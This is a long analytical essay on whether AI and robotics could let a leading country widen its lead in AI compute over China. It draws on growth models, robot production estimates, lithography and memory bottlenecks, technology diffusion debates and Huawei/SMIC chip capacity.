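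The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build input-output tables. The latest detailed set describes 2017 and covers 402 industries. It records, for example, how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder assumes that every worker is replaced by computing power and, for physical work, a $30,000 robot body, while all other production methods stay as they were in 2017.

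He then applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that an economy in von Neumann's model expands by a given factor if its output of every good is at least that many times the amount it used up. The task is to find the mix of industries that allows the largest factor.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a plant worth $1 million can make either $1 million of machinery a year or $1 million of steel, and that $1 million of machinery takes $0.4 million of steel. Nothing wears out, and machinery is all that new plants need. To make $1 million of machinery a year, the economy then needs $1.4 million of plants, of which $0.4 million make steel. If all the machinery goes into new plants, the growth rate is 1/1.4, or about 0.71 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided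 by the growth rate:

0.69 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1 year

If half of the plants made steel instead, some of the steel would be useless, and the economy would need 1.4 years to double.

Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. For each good, the following equation has to hold:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

Solving all the equations together gives the highest possible growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. The next table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds each complication to the ones before it. "Around the clock" allows for maintenance and other unavoidable pauses.

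| Assumption added | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

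This is much faster than any economy has grown. According to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year, fast enough to double in under six years. Binder attributes the difference to the supply of workers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could also make robot workers, investing far more would be profitable.

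In his article, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is about twice as long as for an economy that runs around the clock and reinvests everything, so the figure seems to leave out construction delays. In the series, the doubling time is 2.2 years with delays, costlier mining, and consumption that lowers growth by nearly half. Binder expects competing countries to reinvest more than that, because a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

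He also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly. But in his own series, such an increase raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. The result therefore depends more on cheap robots and computing than he suggests in the article.

Growth could also be faster than in the table, because companies would change their methods once labour was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies drop offices and other things that only people need, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and fewer machines. He assumes a much smaller gain from good management than Davidson and Hadshar do. The best tenth of American plants get at least 50% more output than the average from the same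 inputs, and he expects AI to close only about a third of that gap. His figure for this gain is the better guide for factories because it counts machines as well as workers among the inputs.

### The slower transition

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% now, and construction almost 20%. Before reaching that rate, the United States would have to build up those industries while continuing to feed and house its people.

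The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 broader industries, with consumption held at today's level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is small compared with what the rest of the economy could supply. Electricity takes the longest because it is already a large industry, which leaves less to divert from elsewhere, and because power plants need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

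With today's operating hours and no construction delays, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years, then doubles again in 1.9. Running everything around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. Binder uses electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs it.

The size of the initial investment matters little. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in an automated sector doubles total output in about five years. With only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years, because a sector that doubles every year or so soon makes up for a small start. This is a good reason to take the forecast seriously even if most of the economy is slow to adopt robots. However, both periods begin only when AI and robots can do all the necessary work, so the years spent developing them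 have to be added.

### What robot makers produce now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, start from current production instead.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
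| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time for robots is about three years. Humanoids are growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and customers buy most of them for research or marketing rather than useful work. Robotic arms, which already do a lot of the work in electronics and car factories, are growing slowest.

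Production would speed up if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers. Denain and Rivière estimated the speedup from wartime production. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would cut the doubling time for arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

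Robot makers would first have to build or convert factories. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's model humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers got the entire supply, or about 30 times current humanoid production. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, and installing or repairing chipmaking machines may well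 require such hands.

This limit is likely to rise. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They mostly set aside the possibility of robots building other robots and assume that people run the expansion, so their figures may be too low for a world with very advanced AI.

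A shortage of robots would probably not hold back fab construction for long. According to Denain and Rivière, building a Tesla plant takes about 2,000 workers, so even 500,000 humanoids could staff 250 sites of that size if each replaced one worker. It is less clear whether the robots could do specialised work, or whether there would be chipmaking machines to put in the buildings.

### Whether the averages apply to chips

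Binder's results give little information about chipmaking. The official figures on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each of his 398 industries the average for the broad industry it belongs to. His results therefore assume that a leading-edge fab needs no more equipment per dollar of output than the average electronics maker. The tables also measure machines in dollars, so they can't show that one kind of machine has a single seller, or that its parts depend on skills that take years to learn.

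In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that leading-edge chips could be the main bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of an automated economy's equipment, and that the economy could make up for long delays by starting more projects. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

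His reply works for an economy that is already growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, output becomes about 11 times larger in three years. If equipment takes three years to start working, an industry growing at that rate must have paid for $11 of equipment for every $1 in use. This would be ruinous for the power industry, but an automated economy could afford it for an industry as small as chipmaking.

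At the start of the transition, however, nobody has 11 times as many lithography machines on order, and more money can't much shorten the roughly three years it takes to build the first ones and get them working. The next table compares an economy that doubles every year with the number of EUV machines in use, which grows by about 22% a year under current plans. The last column assumes that nothing changes for three years, and that AI and robots then double the number of new machines delivered each year.

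| Years after full automation | Whole economy, doubling yearly | EUV machines, current plans | EUV machines, faster after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 8 | 256 times | 4.9 times | 22 times |

The first column is too optimistic, since Binder himself expects a slower transition, and the three-year wait is a rough assumption. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Robots would add little to the supply of leading-edge wafers for about the first five years, and could add a lot after that.

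*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that engineers have to run real production wafers to raise a new fab's yield, so some of the wait comes from learning as well as building. Binder partly allows for this in the third part of his series. He adds the time needed to bring a fab into operation, counts 90 days for a wafer to pass through it, and treats the gradual rise in yield as a delay that AI can shorten but not eliminate. He assumes, without evidence from an actual fab, that AI cuts the 90 days to 30 and the start-up time by about the same factor.

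Older production methods wouldn't help with advanced chips either, because no labour-intensive method exists for printing a 3-nanometre circuit. A 1947 steel mill, by contrast, used more workers and less equipment per tonne than a modern one, so it would suit an economy with cheap robots.

The robots would also need chips. Binder assumes that replacing a human brain takes a quadrillion operations per second, and that a server with eight H100s provides about 30 times that. So 100 million robots working at the same time would need about 27 million H100s, more than the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's count of the world's stock. The requirement could be far smaller or larger, because the estimate for the brain spans four orders of magnitude. Some robots could probably use chips from older processes, which are easier to make in large numbers. A country's robot population and heavy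 industry might therefore grow quickly while its supply of advanced AI chips lagged behind.

### Economic objections and Binder's replies

Binder estimates that the limited supply of metals would lower his growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02, although critics often doubt that there are enough raw materials for such growth. He argues that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases have a small effect. If the economy grew fivefold, he estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne because they would have to dig poorer ore.

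Oil is a more serious problem, because building an economy five times larger with today's methods would take more oil than remains. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries, or with nuclear power, would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5 years. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder accepts is too little. Even so, his reply is convincing for raw materials. As *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out, people who expect scarce inputs to stop growth rarely calculate how much growth those inputs would still allow. For chips, the scarce inputs are lithography machines and the skills to make them, and Binder hasn't calculated how much growth they would allow.

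Binder accepts that governments will slow robots down, but thinks they can't stop them permanently. He argues that if one American state banned robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China would gain a much larger industrial base. In an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he again says that competition makes restraint unstable. *Explosive growth from AI automation* likewise concludes that preventing explosive growth would generally require lasting cooperation among many countries.

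This argument is persuasive for ordinary factories, which a permissive country could build for itself, but less so for advanced chips, because a few governments control where EUV machines go. A few years of slow adoption could also decide whether a compute lead grows in time to be useful, though Binder calls such a delay a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. His fastest scenarios assume that permits take no time.

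**Diminishing returns to research.** *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the growth theory behind earlier forecasts by Davidson and others. Many such theories rely on a growing supply of new ideas. Binder avoids this problem because the economy he describes grows by building more of what it already has.

Jones and Tonetti raise the most important objection, which is that output depends on its "weak links", the tasks that people still do slowly while machines speed up the rest. In their model, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They call their paper very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation is spreading.

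Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could take over the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This is right if most workers can learn the remaining work quickly, as they could with simple assembly.

Workers displaced by automation can't quickly fill jobs that take years to learn. A former accountant can't soon replace a specialist who polishes or coats mirrors for EUV machines, and adding more untrained workers would help little. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, also identifies skilled people as a bottleneck in expanding chip manufacturing, but considers a significant expansion plausible. Chip production could therefore stay slow even if AI automated 95% of the work in the economy, as long as the remaining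 5% included these trades. If AI learned them early, production would be limited by the time needed to build the first new machines and to raise yields in new fabs.

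## When a hardware lead grows, holds or shrinks

If AI and robots speed up chip design and fab construction, the leader's compute will grow faster than it does now. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the leader's compute will also grow by a larger factor than the laggard's. Whether it does depends mainly on how long the laggard takes to follow, compared with how long compute takes to double.

### Four ways a lead can develop

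Besides the ratio and the absolute gap, there is a third way to measure a lead, in years. The lead in years is the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level, and it can shrink while the other two hold or grow. If both sides have the same doubling time, then:

ratio = 2^(lead in years ÷ doubling time)

In the simplest case, both sides grow equally fast. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both doubled their compute every year, the United States would go from 7 units to 56 in three years, and China from 1 to 8. The gap would grow from 6 units to 48, but the ratio would stay at seven and China would stay 2.8 years behind. If both doubled every six months, the ratio would still be seven, but China would be 1.4 years behind.

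A head start raises the ratio between the two countries' computing power once. In Binder's example, the first country starts two years early and doubles every year, so it has doubled twice by the time the second begins to grow. After that both double every year, and the ratio stays at four.

In practice, the laggard's computing power will also grow during those two years, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide already grows about 2.5-fold a year. If AI multiplies the leader's yearly growth by another 1.5, and the laggard gets the same boost two years later, the ratio of their computing power rises from seven to about 16 (7 × 1.5 × 1.5) and then stays constant.

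Growth can also depend on size, as it would if more compute led to faster progress. A simple formula for this is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the current size, so a country twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table uses k = 0.1 and starting sizes of 1 and 0.5.

| Year | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Absolute gap |
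|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 9.1 |

The laggard follows the same path as the leader, ten years later, so the lead in years never changes. The ratio of their sizes increases mostly late, taking five years to go from 2 to 3 but only one year to go from 6 to 11. The formula must fail by year 10, when the leader's size would become infinite. If growth stopped at size 10, the laggard would catch up in year 19.

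Finally, the laggard may copy the leader. If the leader's compute doubles every year and the laggard has everything the leader had half a year earlier, the leader keeps about 1.4 times as much compute. This is a strong assumption, because the laggard would have to match the leader's fabs as well as its chip designs. If it can copy only the designs, the leader's chips are 1.4 times as good, and a leader with five times as many chips has seven times the compute. A fixed delay also produces a larger ratio when growth is faster. With the same half-year delay, the ratio would be 4 if compute doubled every three months, and 64 if it doubled every month.

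Faster growth therefore helps the leader only if the laggard's delay shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. Suppose the leader has seven times the laggard's computing power, and growth becomes three times as fast. If the laggard stays as many years behind as before, the ratio rises to 7³, or 343. If the delay also shrinks to a third, the ratio stays at seven.

A lead in years can shrink in this way. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in that era, and that an AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries.

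Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A hundred secret ideas are a one-year lead if rivals find 100 ideas a year, but only a five-week lead if they find 1,000. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The lead in time shrinks dramatically if the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, which also helps its rivals.

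### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson applies size-dependent growth to whole economies, assuming that AI sets off an industrial explosion. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose GDP is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly, and he calls his own conclusions tentative.

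This calculation leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another and all had the same AI, they could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow the United States. To outgrow everyone else, a country needs to produce more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

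Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output without its allies. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. American output is now a third of everyone else's, and an eightfold rise in that ratio, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States 72% of the world total. The comparison is generous to the United States, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from 1%, where an economy can grow a lot before it uses much of the world's resources. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they don't need such a rise.

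The United States has 72% of AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, much more than its share of output, but it depends on its allies for additional chips.

### A lead that depends on allies

Davidson uses ASML to illustrate this dependence. If the United States cut off all trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. He replies that a country might accept that setback. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a United States with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. It could also threaten to end trade in order to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually. And if output doubled every week, he argues, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for lasting dominance.

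This reply works better for a very fast economy than for chipmaking in its first few years of automation. An end to trade would hurt some countries and industries more than others. American farms and car plants would lose some output, while American leading-edge fabs would lose their only source of new EUV machines. Recovery would also take much longer than a few weeks. ASML needed most of a decade to get from working EUV machines to mass production. Even if AI cut that to two years, the leader would go those two years without new EUV machines, and its lead might shrink.

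American AI companies would therefore do better to sell their AI to ASML and TSMC than to replace them. In a discussion under Forethought's essay, Davidson points out that this gives the suppliers a lot of leverage. If an American AI helped ASML develop a much better lithography machine, it is unclear which company would get the profits, because ASML has a monopoly and could wait six months for the laggard's AI to become good enough, then work with the laggard. If the leader tried to build its own machines, ASML and the laggard could cooperate and recover some of the lost lead.

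Export controls weaken ASML's threat to work with China, since ASML can't sell EUV machines there without the Dutch government's permission. That government therefore holds some of the leverage. The leader could offer to buy ASML, or pay its suppliers to work for an American competitor. But the competitor would still need skilled staff and many months' worth of mirrors and other parts, and the suppliers already have more orders than they can easily fill.

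Allies could also keep more of the chips. If this cut the American share of world compute from 72% to 52%, the American lead over China would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1. The whole bloc's lead wouldn't change. Whether this shift counts as a loss depends on what the lead is for. The bloc could still outproduce China in AI services, but the largest American training runs would be smaller unless American companies could rent the chips in allied countries.

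Allies may also fear that the United States will abandon them once it no longer needs them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together. For chips, mutual dependence probably helps more at first, because no member of the bloc can make an advanced AI chip alone. If AI eventually let the United States make these chips alone, that protection would disappear, and allies who expected this would have good reason to share less knowledge now.

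### How quickly technology spreads

Davidson considers diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Rivals can copy discoveries that were difficult for the leader to make. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century partly because they could copy in this way. AI companies also reveal a lot without meaning to. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the compute used to answer a question, which made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and their engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to see how it works.

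Companies in the leading country would have strong incentives to spread the technology. AI can supply mental work, but most factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build better robots with German machines. Davidson expects competition between AI companies to make such deals common, so that most manufacturing after advanced AI arrives would take place outside the United States. Each sale also gives the buyer's country some knowledge of how to make the technology. This reduces the American lead, but the seller has no reason to take that into account. To protect the lead, the government would have to block many profitable sales.

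Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their current export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether such a bloc would reach more than 90% of world output.

In the past, technology has sometimes spread quickly between countries and sometimes slowly. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but as Kokotajlo recalls, spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise out of the country. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Mali's income per head at roughly a fifth of Britain's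 in 1800 and about a twenty-fifth today. Most industrial technology has long been public, so secrecy alone can't explain that gap. A country that is behind also needs the factories, skills and money to use what it learns.

Kokotajlo argued in the discussion under Forethought's essay that technology would leak less once AI does the research, because people steal and copy at a human pace. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster, rival engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because few or no people would know the important secrets and a company could prevent leaks by its AIs more easily than leaks by a whole industry of employees.

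Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention does, since both would use AI and copying starts with more clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but suspected that rivals learn more from products and publications than from spies. The two had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader with superhuman AI and rivals with only human engineers, while Davidson assumed that China would have similar AI six months later.

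Six months could still be a large handicap. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, AI eventually makes algorithmic research 100 times faster. At that point, a project six months behind has AI that still can't match the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that a gap like this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying might then be too slow. Neither has evidence that the software loop will be that fast, and Kokotajlo calls the scenario an extremely unconfident best guess.

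The argument is weaker for hardware than for software. Davidson points out that the software loop must eventually slow down, after which the laggard gets roughly equal AI. If building up industry takes many more years, the laggard has time to catch up. Expanding chipmaking probably would take years, because the wait for additional lithography machines is roughly three years. A six-month monopoly on the best AI would therefore end long before the first extra machine it helped to build started making chips.

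Kokotajlo answers that the two processes will overlap, and that six months might be enough for the leader to get more than half of the world's production, counting only production that is useful for further growth. For ordinary output, the United States would have to triple its production to go from a quarter of the world total to half while everyone else stood still. Doing that in six months means doubling every 3.8 months. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether industry could double in under three months that soon. Estimates based on current production methods put the doubling time for the whole economy at one to three years, and chipmaking would start more slowly.

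The other reason is that the leader can't keep a hardware loop inside a data centre. A company can train a better model on its own computers and tell nobody how it works. But to get better chips out of its AI, it has to involve TSMC, ASML and many of the thousands of companies that supply them, in several countries. Kokotajlo himself wrote in 2019 that "Entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects", and the chip industry is much closer to an economy than to an AI project. The leader could perhaps give its suppliers finished designs and instructions without the AI that produced them, but the designs and instructions would also be worth stealing.

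### How long the leader has the better AI to itself

The time by which open-weight models lag behind the leading AI models is some evidence of how long the leader's advantage in AI lasts today. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. A laggard's engineers could use open-weight models for chip design even if the leader stopped selling access to its own AI.

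Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones range from three to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, put the lag at around three months in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it was four months on average by May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of ability. The newest estimate, dated 3 December, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago proprietary models first reached an open-weight model's score. It finds China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

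The lag is longer in some fields. It was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, a skill useful in robotics. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The British AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months there, down from an earlier range of six to ten, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. None of these estimates covers chip design, where the lag could be longer because companies such as Nvidia train models on private designs.

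The true lag may also be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tailor their models to public tests, intentionally or not. If Epoch AI's four-month average were understated by the same factor, the true lag would be about eight months. The leader's companies also use new models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with the model that helped design Jalapeño. This could add several months during which only the leader has the best tools.

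Policy can lengthen the lag further. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. American AI companies had also made it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress relied on distillation. Nine months is a forecast of what these measures might achieve, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's 93 days.

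The next table shows how much a temporary monopoly on better AI could add to a compute lead of seven to one. It assumes that AI multiplies the leader's yearly growth in compute by an extra factor, and that the laggard gets the same extra growth once its AI catches up:

new ratio = 7 × (extra yearly factor)^(years of monopoly)

| Leader's monopoly on the AI | Extra factor of 1.5 a year | Extra factor of 2 a year | Extra factor of 4 a year |
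|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 9 months | 9 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 18 months | 13 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 56 to 1 |

Even an extra factor of 1.5 a year would be hard to achieve, because Nvidia's chips would have to improve almost twice as fast as they do now. With that factor and today's lag of a few months, the lead would hardly grow. Only much faster growth or a much longer monopoly would make a large difference. Doubling the nine-month forecast to correct for public tests gives roughly the figure in the 18-month row, so that figure is possible but well above current measurements.

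In a more extreme example from Forethought, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world if it alone had the best AI. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's holdings would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson thinks this is possible but unlikely. Production of lithography machines could not grow nearly that fast in the first years of automation.

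A laggard that caught up in AI might still not increase its compute as fast as the leader. A country without EUV machines can't mass-produce chips on the best processes, however good its designs are, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's could keep rising. The lead would then depend more on export controls than on AI, and it would last only as long as the allies enforced the controls and the laggard found no other way to make enough chips.

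## What the trailing country's own manufacturing base can do

Premise 5 is that the trailing country cannot offset the leader's gains with its own factories or by copying the leader's technology. China is a demanding test of this premise because it has the world's largest stock of industrial robots, AI models only months behind the best American ones, and a government determined to have chips made domestically. But it has no EUV machines in production and makes very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

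### Huawei's output and the memory it needs

Huawei is expected to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. Even that is more than China can make by itself. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 probably use a cheaper, slower kind of memory, which Chinese companies already make in quantity. The remaining 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or have smuggled in since. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

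Many of Huawei's logic dies have also come from abroad. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about three million dies from TSMC, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million H100s.

China's own HBM production is growing fast. CXMT, its largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, this rises to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The table shows what that would mean for Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents per year.

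| Year and source of memory | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 to 1 |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | 23 million | about 200 to 1 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 100 million | about 100 to 1 |
| 2030, Chinese HBM only, optimistic | 12–18 million | about 400 million | 22–33 to 1 |

The 2030 figure for Nvidia is an extrapolation that assumes its output doubles every year after 2028. Epoch AI expects slightly faster growth between 2026 and 2028.

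If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei is catching up in relative terms, though the absolute gap keeps growing. But even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only about the same percentage of Nvidia's as it is now with foreign memory. Before then, it could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's, unless Huawei smuggles more HBM or keeps building chips around slower memory. Smuggling is unlikely to change this much. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

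Memory supply will gradually account for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei, and chip quality will account for more. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is about 200 times what Huawei can get from Chinese-made HBM. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to fall to 11 times in memory but rise to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte, which would reduce the overall ratio to about 100.

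Huawei's best AI chip in 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Its successor, the 960DT, is now due in early rather than late 2027, and Huawei says each generation will roughly double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs in one data centre, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

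Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. This could help a Chinese company train a competitive model, but it doesn't add to the country's total compute. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

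### Fewer working transistors per wafer

SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced logic chips, has to print fine patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It splits each pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer several times. CSIS compares this to creating a detailed image with several less detailed stencils. Each extra exposure takes machine time and may be slightly misaligned with the others.

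SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips packs 224 million. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a phone chip made on N+3 is also much less energy-efficient than its foreign competitors.

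*Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, cites industry insiders who put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, a consultant gave LaPedus earlier estimates of 25% to 46% for three Huawei chips of different sizes on a 7-nanometre-class process. If SMIC has half of TSMC's transistor density and half its yield, it gets about a quarter as many working transistors from each wafer.

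AI has more room to raise yields at SMIC than at TSMC because SMIC's yields are lower. If AI-assisted process control raised a fab's yield from 40% to 60%, the fab would get 50% more good chips, while a fab already at 80% can gain at most 25%. AI could therefore shrink the leader's advantage in yield. However, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects yield problems at SMIC because of the tightly packed metal wiring it prints with multiple DUV exposures. Better process control can reduce these problems, but SMIC would still need the extra exposures. Huawei also couldn't pair all the extra logic dies with HBM as long as memory is the tightest limit.

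Chinese chipmakers can't improve transistor density much further with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. They "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools, David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times. Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic and expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser.

Huawei's alternative is to stack one logic die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that Huawei's first phone chip of this kind is already in mass production. Huawei claims that the method raised the number of transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint by about 54%.

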